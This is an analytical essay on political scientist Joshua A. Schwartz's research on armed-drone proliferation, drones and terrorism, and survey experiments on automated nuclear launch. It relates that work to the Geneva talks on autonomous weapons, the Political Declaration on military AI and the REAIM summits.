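# What Joshua A. Schwartz's research implies for arms control of military AI

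## Schwartz's research and the talks on military AI

Joshua A. Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how armed drones spread between countries, how the public judges the use of force, and whether nuclear threats work better when a machine is ready to carry them out. His work bears on military AI, which governments are trying to regulate mainly through two efforts. The first is the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The second is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023.

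Much of Schwartz's evidence comes from subjects related to military AI. A drone with a human pilot on the ground differs from a weapon that picks its own targets, and a survey answer is very different from a government's vote. How far his findings apply to regulating military AI therefore depends on the case.

### Three lines of research

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists Schwartz as an assistant professor of international relations at the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology. In an interview with Carnegie Mellon University, he said he studies what makes military technology spread, what shapes public opinion on the use of force, and when force is effective. His examples were the worldwide spread of armed drones, public attitudes to chemical and nuclear weapons, and the use of drones against terrorist groups.

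Schwartz thinks more broadly, throughout the interview, that people overrate the benefits of using force and underrate those of backing down. Staying out of a war, or leaving one, can in his view spare a country the war weariness that would make its next threat less believable, whereas the usual view is that a state that backs down looks weak the next time. In an early article, which Schwartz (2020) lists in his curriculum vitae, he and Christopher Blair examined whether women leaders make more credible threats, given that the American public punishes them more than men for backing down. Automated nuclear launch is an extreme case of this problem, because a leader who has handed the decision to a machine may no longer be able to back down.

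Schwartz has worked repeatedly with two co-authors, Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz. Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, worked with him on drones and terrorism. MIT News quotes their conclusion in the Washington Post that armed drones "appear to be an effective counterterrorism tool", whatever ethical concerns the drones raise. Schwartz therefore recommends limits on a weapon he thinks is effective. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with both men on the drone proliferation study *Who's Prone to Drone?*. He also wrote with Schwartz on nuclear weapons, and the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology lists their article "Putting Armageddon on Autopilot" among its recent work. Horowitz is a former Pentagon official, so he has served one of the governments whose policy is at issue.

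### Drones, autonomous weapons and decision support

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. People fly most of the drones in Schwartz's proliferation data remotely, and a person decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The UN expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without intervention.

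The same aircraft can count as semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, depending on whether a person or the machine chooses the target. A 2021 Reuters report, published in the Cyprus Mail as *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, treated drones as semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons as a separate class with no human "kill switch". By November 2026, however, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not in wide use, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

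States also have an interest in where the line is drawn. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Turkey said it understood the experts' text to allow autonomous functions such as navigation and self-protection, provided they stay within limits that a human authorized beforehand. Turkey added that references to human control should not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

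A third use of AI is decision support, in which software might combine intelligence reports or rank possible targets, but an officer makes the decision. The danger is that the officer will approve whatever the software suggests, a tendency known as automation bias. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover most such software, even where the human decision had become a formality.

Because of these distinctions, data on which states acquired remotely flown drones are evidence about autonomous weapons only to the extent that the two technologies spread for similar reasons and by similar routes.

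### The Geneva talks

The CCW restricts particular weapons through five separate protocols, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would be a sixth. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2013 the parties decided to begin discussing autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties moved the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2021 the Red Cross and several campaign groups pressed for treaty negotiations, but states agreed only to continue discussions. In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more concrete task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

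They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarized it for a preparatory meeting the following week; an automatic transcript appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report contains

- a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons,
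- a statement that international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) applies to them,
- a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with that law,
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and measures on responsibility.

The parties had failed for a decade to agree on even this much, and reaching agreement required concessions. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise called the report "significantly watered down", but noted record support for negotiating binding rules.

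The parties disagreed in their September statements about what should come next. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Austria argued that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that mixed binding and political commitments. France was ready to negotiate but would also accept less if others objected. Russia saw no convincing case for any new restriction, pointed to the advantages of autonomous weapons, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatizing new technology. China welcomed the report and supported developing rules within the convention, but did not commit to a binding text.

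The US took a more accommodating tone than Russia. The American delegate praised the report, asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting time, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply existing law. But when the review conference opened in November, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Washington was expected to oppose starting negotiations on a binding treaty.

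Supporters of binding rules far outnumber opponents, though the totals come from campaigners. Edwards cites a count by the coalition Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour and about a dozen opposed, among them the United States, Israel and Russia. The opponents include states with the means to build the weapons. The coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the November conference, gives a lower count of supporters.

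Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) went into that conference with a proposal to launch negotiations. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his reading of motives deserves some caution, but the sequence of drafts is informative. Early in the week, a majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still included negotiating prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

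On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the work to distinguish weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that states may keep but should regulate. The parties have not settled whether the instrument will be legally binding, and the consensus rule gives Russia and the United States each a veto over that decision.

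States can avoid that veto in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes a December 2024 resolution that called for informal consultations in New York in 2025. A treaty from New York could be stricter, but the states most likely to field autonomous weapons might stay out of it. India, South Korea and South Africa all warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and South Africa also demanded negotiations.

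### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The Political Declaration is not legally binding, so it avoids the dispute over legal force. It also covers far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" includes decision support, intelligence work and even payroll and recruiting software. Both men worked for the US military establishment, Steene helped develop the declaration, and they wrote to promote it, so their interpretation reflects its sponsors' view.

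Its ten measures are mostly rules of good management. States should review the legality of their systems, give each a well-defined use, test it throughout its life and train the people who use it, partly to guard against automation bias. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

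None of the Declaration's measures prohibits a weapon, restricts exports or mentions nuclear arms, and the Declaration does not provide for outside inspection. It calls for methods and data that a state's own defence personnel can audit, and Steene and Jenks stress that this gives outsiders no such access. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but they can decide for themselves what is appropriate.

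Support grew quickly at first. Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023, and 47 had done so later that month, according to Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. By the endorsers' first plenary meeting in March 2024, the total was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China, Russia and North Korea were not on the November 2023 list, according to Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*. A state can support both the Declaration and a treaty. Austria agreed to help chair the Declaration's working groups and later joined the seven states that proposed negotiations in Geneva.

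The Declaration's standing under the current US administration is uncertain. The nearest evidence comes from a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States unveiled the Declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the closing document. Like the Declaration, the document was non-binding, and its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and robust testing, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The refusal shows that the US government was unwilling to sign commitments much like those its predecessor had promoted, though it does not amount to withdrawing from the Declaration.

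This was a change for the United States. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research school, reports that both powers endorsed the 2023 summit's document and that only the United States endorsed the 2024 one. (The Reuters story in Dawn leaves China out in both years, but it doesn't distinguish between the two summits.) Overall support also fell. Of the 85 states at A Coruña, 35 signed at the summit. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but afraid of binding themselves while their adversaries race ahead.

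### Schwartz's proposals and the existing talks

Schwartz makes two arms control proposals, one on the international trade in armed drones and the other for a ban on automated nuclear launch. Neither fits easily into the existing forums. The Geneva talks deal with autonomous weapons, while most of the drones in his data have human pilots, and the Political Declaration has no rule on sales. Nuclear launch falls outside both the Geneva talks, which are held under a convention on conventional weapons, and the Declaration's ten measures. REAIM came closer to addressing nuclear launch, since an expert commission attached to it recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, but RSIS notes that the A Coruña document omitted the recommendation.

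Schwartz's findings apply to the CCW or the Declaration only by inference, and some inferences are stronger than others. Drone proliferation is a reasonable though imperfect precedent for autonomous weapons because it shows how states responded to an earlier military technology and to attempts to restrict its sale. The work on automated launch deals directly with delegating a lethal decision to a machine, but in a nuclear crisis, where the purpose is to frighten an opponent into yielding. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone usually intends to strike a target, not to make a threat. The opinion research is the least directly relevant to the talks. Attitudes to chemical or nuclear weapons may resemble attitudes to autonomous ones, but even a hostile public affects the talks only if governments have reason to heed it.

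## The spread of armed drones and the limits of export controls

Before 2011, only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones. Between 2011 and 2019, 18 more countries obtained them. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States supplied only France. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) report these counts in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a Foreign Affairs article reprinted in Majalla, and conclude that American export limits did not stop armed drones from spreading. The limits mainly affected which countries got drones and who sold them.

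### Who obtained armed drones

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2022) uses statistical analysis of global data from 1994 to 2019 to examine separately which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them. A government can want drones for years but fail to get them if nobody will sell them and its own engineers can't build them. Pursuit is therefore closer to a measure of demand, while obtaining drones also depends on supply.

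From 1994 to 2010, democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly in how likely they were to pursue or obtain armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. The authors attribute the change to China's arrival as an exporter. Few governments could buy armed drones before China began selling them with fewer conditions than the United States. The governments that gained most were those the United States was reluctant to supply. Non-democracies may also have pursued armed drones more because they now had a willing seller.

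The article that Majalla reprinted estimates that from 2011 to 2019 a non-democracy was over eight times as likely as a democracy to get armed drones. *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020), on the trade site DroneXL, gives a figure of four times, but the article's own estimate is the better guide. Acquisition was still rare, since only 18 countries got armed drones in those nine years.

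Timing alone would not establish this explanation, because much else changed around 2011, including the outbreak of wars in Libya and Syria. The purchase records are stronger evidence, since nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies in the year they first acquired armed drones. The finding for the earlier period is weaker than it sounds. Only three countries had armed drones before 2011, so a statistical test could easily miss a real effect of regime type on who obtained them.

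Supply only partly explains the spread of armed drones. Schwartz and his coauthors also found that security threats such as terrorism drove it, and that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones. A government that wants drones for prestige may still want them even if an analyst shows that they are easy to shoot down.

### The missile rules and the drone market

The American limits came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement formed in 1987 that now has 35 members. It was meant to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Members are supposed to refuse most exports of "Category I" systems, which can fly more than 300 kilometres carrying more than 500 kilograms. The rule covered drones because 1980s drones resembled missiles, and many made one-way flights to test missile accuracy. It still applied to modern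 armed drones, even though they can fly for hours and return to base.

China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it says that it follows the guidelines anyway and that its export models fall just below the Category I limits. It also places fewer conditions on buyers. American policy from 2015 required buyers to obey international humanitarian and human rights law, and Washington could cut off spare parts and ammunition if they did not. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Jordan, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all asked the United States for armed drones, were turned down, and bought Chinese ones. These four cases are the most persuasive part of the argument because the same buyers tried both suppliers.

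The United States responded by loosening its export rules. In July 2020 the first Trump administration reclassified drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour, exempting them from the presumption of refusal. The Biden administration kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an American official told Reuters the aim was to lead the market "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Some analysts welcome the change on principle. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the targeted spread of American drones and missiles as part of the solution.

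The first round of loosening did not win back the market for the United States. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. CNAS blames the MTCR for giving Turkey and China their opening. But it also credits Turkey's quick deliveries and the publicity its drones earned in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, so American rules were evidently not the only reason buyers went elsewhere.

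Turkey also complicates the claim that outsiders undercut the MTCR, because it is a member. Its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kilograms, so the strictest rule does not apply to it. By 2021 Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier of military drones. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against the spread of drones, counted 48 states operating larger armed drones in March 2025 (*Armed Drone Proliferation*, 2025). Of these, 23 had first acquired them from Turkey. The group says Turkey appears willing to sell to almost anyone, and that China's exports have declined.

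The finding about non-democracies therefore describes a market that has since changed. Schwartz's data end in 2019, and the newer operators on Drone Wars UK's list include Italy, Romania and Albania as well as Rwanda. Regime type may matter less when the leading seller is a NATO member that supplies both democracies and non-democracies. Turkey's rise seems to strengthen the more general finding that a new supplier can quickly change who has a weapon, since this has happened twice in about a decade.

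### Why governments want armed drones

Weapons that work are harder to restrict through export controls. In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022) studied every country they counted as having armed drones between 2001 and 2019. They found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism.

The terrorism study counted 18 countries with armed drones in total. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, describe its list as the United States, Israel, the United Kingdom and 15 countries that acquired them later. The Foreign Affairs article also uses the figure 18, but only for countries that obtained drones after 2010. Adding the three early possessors brings its total to 21. The two works may have defined or dated possession differently, which would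 explain the difference of three.

The researchers used the Global Terrorism Database to compare the yearly numbers of attacks and deaths in each country before and after it acquired armed drones. One of their methods, two-way fixed effects, accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and shocks that hit all of them in the same year. They also adjusted for regime type, civil war, income, American counterterrorism aid and terrorism in neighbouring countries. Earlier research had mostly examined the short-term effects of American strikes in Pakistan. Yearly data from many countries could reveal slower harms, such as civilians joining the militants out of anger at the strikes.

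In the main analysis of *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) estimate that acquiring armed drones reduced terrorism by about six attacks and 31 deaths a year. These are reductions of 35 and 75 percent, which implies that a typical country would otherwise have suffered about 17 attacks and 41 deaths. They warn that the size of the reductions depends on the choice of model, and say they are more confident that terrorism falls than about how much.

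That confidence has limits too, because governments choose when to acquire drones. If a government buys them in the worst year of an insurgency, attacks would probably fall afterwards anyway. If it buys them along with better intelligence and new commando units, the estimated effect of drones may include the effects of those other changes. Adjusting for civil war helps with the first problem but not much with the second. Countries also acquired drones in different years, so two-way fixed effects partly uses early adopters as the comparison for later ones, which can distort the average if the effect grows or fades over time. The journal article's phrase "associated with" is therefore safer than the newspaper piece's claim that drones lead to fewer attacks.

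The newspaper piece also argues that the results strengthen the case that the benefits of drones outweigh their drawbacks. But the study measured only one benefit. The same piece cites an estimate that American strikes killed up to 2,220 civilians after 2010, and the terrorism figures don't include such deaths.

Governments' beliefs about whether drones reduce terrorism matter as much for arms control as the drones' actual effect. The study does not show that governments bought drones because they expected less terrorism, but it gives them a reason to buy them. Schwartz and Fuhrmann expected the spread of drones to "continue apace".

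Views on how useful drones are in wars between armies have shifted. When almost a dozen states had armed drones, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann judged in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that they would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defences could shoot them down. The 2020 Foreign Affairs article still described them as of limited use in defended airspace, but noted how badly they had hurt Armenia's older defences. According to the summary in CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025), a July 2025 Foreign Affairs article by Schwartz, Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn treats recent operations by Ukraine and Israel as a turning point that showed the growing power of cheap, AI-enabled drones against traditional military equipment.

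Others think the enthusiasm has gone too far. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Are Not the Future of War* argues that drones cannot seize ground, hold it or force a population to submit. CNAS's earlier report on Ukraine, *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, in part because each kept adapting to the other. These objections do little to weaken demand, because an army that needs troops to hold a town will still want drones to watch the road and hit what moves on it, especially if the enemy has them.

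### Drones in civil wars

The terrorism study looked at what drones do for the governments that own them, but in civil wars rebels and foreign patrons have them too. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, a Lawfare article (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos 2025), cites data showing that from 2018 to 2023 the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, and the number of non-state groups that had launched a drone attack rose from six to 91.

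They argue first that drones make civil wars more likely to start. A rebel group needs some chance of success before it takes on a government, and air power used to be out of its reach. A military helicopter costs several million dollars, while a commercial drone costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and a fighter can fit it with explosives. Drones can also make civil wars less likely, since a government can use them to spot a rebellion early.

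Drones also make it easier for foreign governments to intervene in other countries' wars, because they cost less than most other weapons and don't put pilots at risk. In Sudan, Iran sent drones to the army, Egypt sent Turkish ones, and the United Arab Emirates supplied the rebel Rapid Support Forces with Chinese models. Rwandan drone strikes helped M23 rebels capture Goma and Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. An earlier M23 rebellion, in 2012 and 2013, had no air support and failed.

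Drones can prolong a war once it has begun. Constant surveillance makes surprise difficult, and soldiers who advance in the open come under precise attack from cheap weapons. Governments lose the chance of a quick win, and foreign support for both sides keeps the war going. Schwartz and his co-authors describe Azerbaijan's rapid victory over Armenia as an exception, which they attribute to Armenia's weak air defences and poor tactics.

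These arguments rest on reasoning and cases, without a statistical test like those in Schwartz's earlier work, so the paper presents them cautiously. Foreign intervention is the best documented of the three effects, because the suppliers and the aircraft are known. The claim about how wars start is harder to check, because doing so requires knowing which rebellions would not have happened without drones.

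### The proposed treaty on drone transfers

Schwartz and his two colleagues want explicit treaty language to restrict the supply of drones to any side in a civil war, with all the major exporters taking part. They consider an informal arrangement too weak. Some lawyers already read the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, as covering drones, but Schwartz and his colleagues want the rule spelled out. They suggest starting with commercial drones. They also argue that an agreement would suit the United States, because the MTCR restricts American sales but not Chinese ones, and a treaty would hold both countries to the same standard.

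*Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), confirms that no binding instrument deals specifically with armed drones and that existing export arrangements cover only parts of the problem.

The proposed drone treaty is best suited to foreign intervention, because few countries build aircraft like the Wing Loong or the TB2 and a government has to decide to send them. But Sudan shows how hard the treaty would be to enforce. Foreign states sent drones there in violation of a binding UN arms embargo, which covered at least some of the fighters. The Lawfare article doesn't explain how a drone treaty would be enforced any better.

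"All the major exporters" is also a demanding condition. China's signature would have been essential in 2015, and Turkey's would be today. Iran would have to join too, although its policy is to arm Hezbollah and the Houthis with drones. Each time the market changes, the treaty could need a new member that has just begun to profit from staying out.

Such a treaty would do little to stop people from building their own drones. The authors themselves describe an engineer with a rebel force in Myanmar who builds drones in a cave from 3-D-printed pieces, parts scavenged from Chinese commercial models and advice from online chat rooms. A treaty that stopped every shipment of military drones to Myanmar would not stop this work. Controls on parts might slow it, but farmers and power companies use many of the same parts.

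China has tightened its export controls on drone parts. In March 2025 the authors thought that its stricter export rules of the previous year might signal a willingness to reach an agreement with Washington. Beijing went further in October 2026, announcing rules that from 18 November require export licences for autopilots made for drones, certain engines, and drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more, according to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026). *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, gives non-proliferation as one of the reasons.

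In August 2026 China announced strict case-by-case review of drones and drone parts bound for the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). Days later the United States relaxed its own rules, raising the threshold for national security controls on certain drones from 30 minutes of flight to three hours, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026). *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, by the law firm Steptoe, attributes the change partly to how easily buyers can now get such items elsewhere. Schwartz and his co-authors applied much the same reasoning to China in 2020.

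China and the United States moved in opposite directions on export controls, but both now treat three hours of flight as an important threshold, which would give negotiators a shared technical starting point. That threshold would miss most of the small drones that rebels convert, which fly for much less time. The American interest in a deal has also weakened since the Lawfare article appeared. The article's argument depended on the MTCR constraining Washington, which has since removed much of that constraint.

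### What the drone record implies for the Political Declaration

When the United States refused to sell armed drones, it avoided supplying them itself but changed little for the buyers, who could go elsewhere. This work suggests, by inference, that the Political Declaration has a similar limit. It binds only the states that endorse it, and only politically. China and Russia have not endorsed it. If endorsers refuse to sell a poorly tested targeting system, a customer may be able to buy something similar from a supplier that has not endorsed the Declaration. More endorsements from states that neither build nor export these systems would do little to prevent this.

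Armed drones are a fairly close comparison for military AI when the AI is built into drones. SIPRI reports that states are moving toward more autonomous, AI-integrated aircraft. These come from the same kind of factories as piloted ones, so a country that sells armed drones today is well placed to sell autonomous ones.

Export controls would probably achieve less against military AI than they have against drones, because software is easier to copy and transfer. A seller has to ship an aircraft and can later withhold spare parts and ammunition. A program can cross a border as a file, and the buyer can install it on a thousand aircraft as easily as on one. Governments do try to control software. DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026) notes that China's new rules cover it. The American rule of August, by contrast,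 removed national security controls on software for drones below the three-hour line. Copying the code does not provide the whole capability, since a military program still needs sensors, data from the field and people who can maintain it.

The other difference, which favours the Declaration, is that its rules help a country even if no other country follows them. Testing a system before deployment, or training officers not to trust it blindly, makes accidents by a country's own forces less likely. An export ban, by contrast, achieves little once the buyer finds another seller. The Declaration's rules are therefore still useful without China, though its absence may make the rules harder to follow if commanders come to believe that careful testing lets a rival field new weapons first.

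Endorsers could try to extend the Declaration's standards to other states by making them a condition of arms sales, but buyers could again turn to suppliers that don't impose them. When Washington attached conditions on lawful use to its drone sales in 2015, customers who disliked the terms could buy from China.

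## Automated nuclear launch and the proposal to ban it

Much of the effort to restrict armed drones failed because governments wanted them. It is much less clear that any government wants automated nuclear launch, a system that can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision once someone has switched it on. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say a government might want one because a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine may frighten an opponent more than a leader who keeps it. They consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them, but they worry that other governments will be tempted.

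### Why a machine could make a threat more believable

Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the target can hit back. If Russia invaded a NATO country and threatened a nuclear strike on anyone who intervened, carrying out the threat would probably bring nuclear retaliation, so NATO could reason that no sane leader would do it. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, Schwartz's co-author on the drone studies, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence, because other governments do not believe threats to use them for offensive purposes.

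Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, thought a leader could get around this. The leader only has to persuade others that the crisis might slip out of his control, not that he would choose nuclear war. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car has the advantage, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash. This works only if the other driver sees him do it, and if both drivers throw out their wheels, they collide.

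Leaders can give up some control over nuclear launch by staking their reputation on a public threat, putting missiles on hair-trigger alert, or letting junior officers launch. In all these cases, a person still has to decide to fire, barring a malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation goes further, because a computer will launch when its sensors detect the programmed trigger, even if the result is suicidal, unless its programmers have designed it to account for the consequences.

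Some human choice remains even then, because people have to design the system, switch it on and, if it has an override, decide not to use it. An override would leave the leader with the choice he was trying to give up, but without one a faulty sensor could start a war. A leader who wanted to coerce an opponent would therefore have a reason to leave out the off switch that the Political Declaration calls for.

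### Dead Hand and the case for an American version

The nearest historical precedent is a Soviet system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once active, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the Soviet leadership, the leaders were presumed dead and the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

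Dead Hand therefore kept a human operator, and its purpose was to guarantee retaliation after a first strike. It is good evidence that fear of losing its leadership can push a nuclear power a long way toward automation, but not that a state would automate launch to seize territory. The system may still exist. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who described it as improved and functioning.

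Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin think the United States may need a system more automated than the Soviet Union's Dead Hand. They worry that the time between an attack's launch and its arrival is shrinking. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. The president would therefore choose responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and direct it. Unlike Dead Hand, which waited for the leadership to go silent, this system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

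They present this as one of four options. The other three are forces that can survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning, and new missiles that would put adversaries under the same time pressure. They say they mainly want the US government to deal with the problem somehow, and they concede that AI fails often and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars. A reply in War on the Rocks, the online national security magazine that published their article, called an autonomous command system "a recipe for disaster".

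Past false alarms support the critics' case. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and did not pass it on. A system like the one Lowther and McGiffin describe would have no officer to make that judgment, and a shorter response time leaves less time to catch a mistake. Their argument is also weaker for a country whose forces can survive a first strike, since it does not have to respond within six minutes.

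Some people do turn to automation under pressure, however. The researcher Jacquelyn Schneider has run war games in which an enemy threatens a country's nuclear command system. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, many players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate launch completely. The designers of Dead Hand had the same motive. But the players rarely explained how such a system would work, and a short, stressful game is a poor guide to what a defence ministry would build.

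### Three experiments in Britain

There is no historical case of a state using an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments, which give respondents different versions of a scenario and compare their answers. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

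Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support Britain crossing it, which measures the threat's effectiveness, and estimated how likely Russia was to launch by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line. The citizens in the table below each saw either the automated or the human-controlled threat. The Members of Parliament (MPs) saw both, in random order, because there were too few to split into groups.

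| Respondents | Credibility of the automated threat | Effectiveness of the automated threat | Perceived accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% for the human-controlled threat | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher: support for defying it about 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

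The September 2023 experiment was the only one in which automation made nuclear threats both more credible and more effective. It also had the strongest wording, since respondents read that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might well have an override. Without it, citizens still found the automated threat more credible, but they were not significantly more willing to back down.

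*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, War on the Rocks, August 2026) reports that credibility rose by over 13 points among the public, compared with 12.3 in the September 2023 experiment. The higher figure probably comes from the February 2024 experiment, since the article describes a sample of more than 1,000 citizens. It is easy to confuse with the rise of just over 13 points in perceived accident risk found in September 2023.

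The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. They became less willing to defy Russia without becoming more convinced that Russia would carry out its threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that because nobody can bargain with a computer, MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs may have thought voters would more readily accept an unprecedented machine threat as a reason for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

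A third possibility is chance, since nine points in a sample of 117 is a net shift of about ten people. The MPs saw both versions, so some may also have guessed what the researchers expected, but they would then probably have raised their credibility estimates too.

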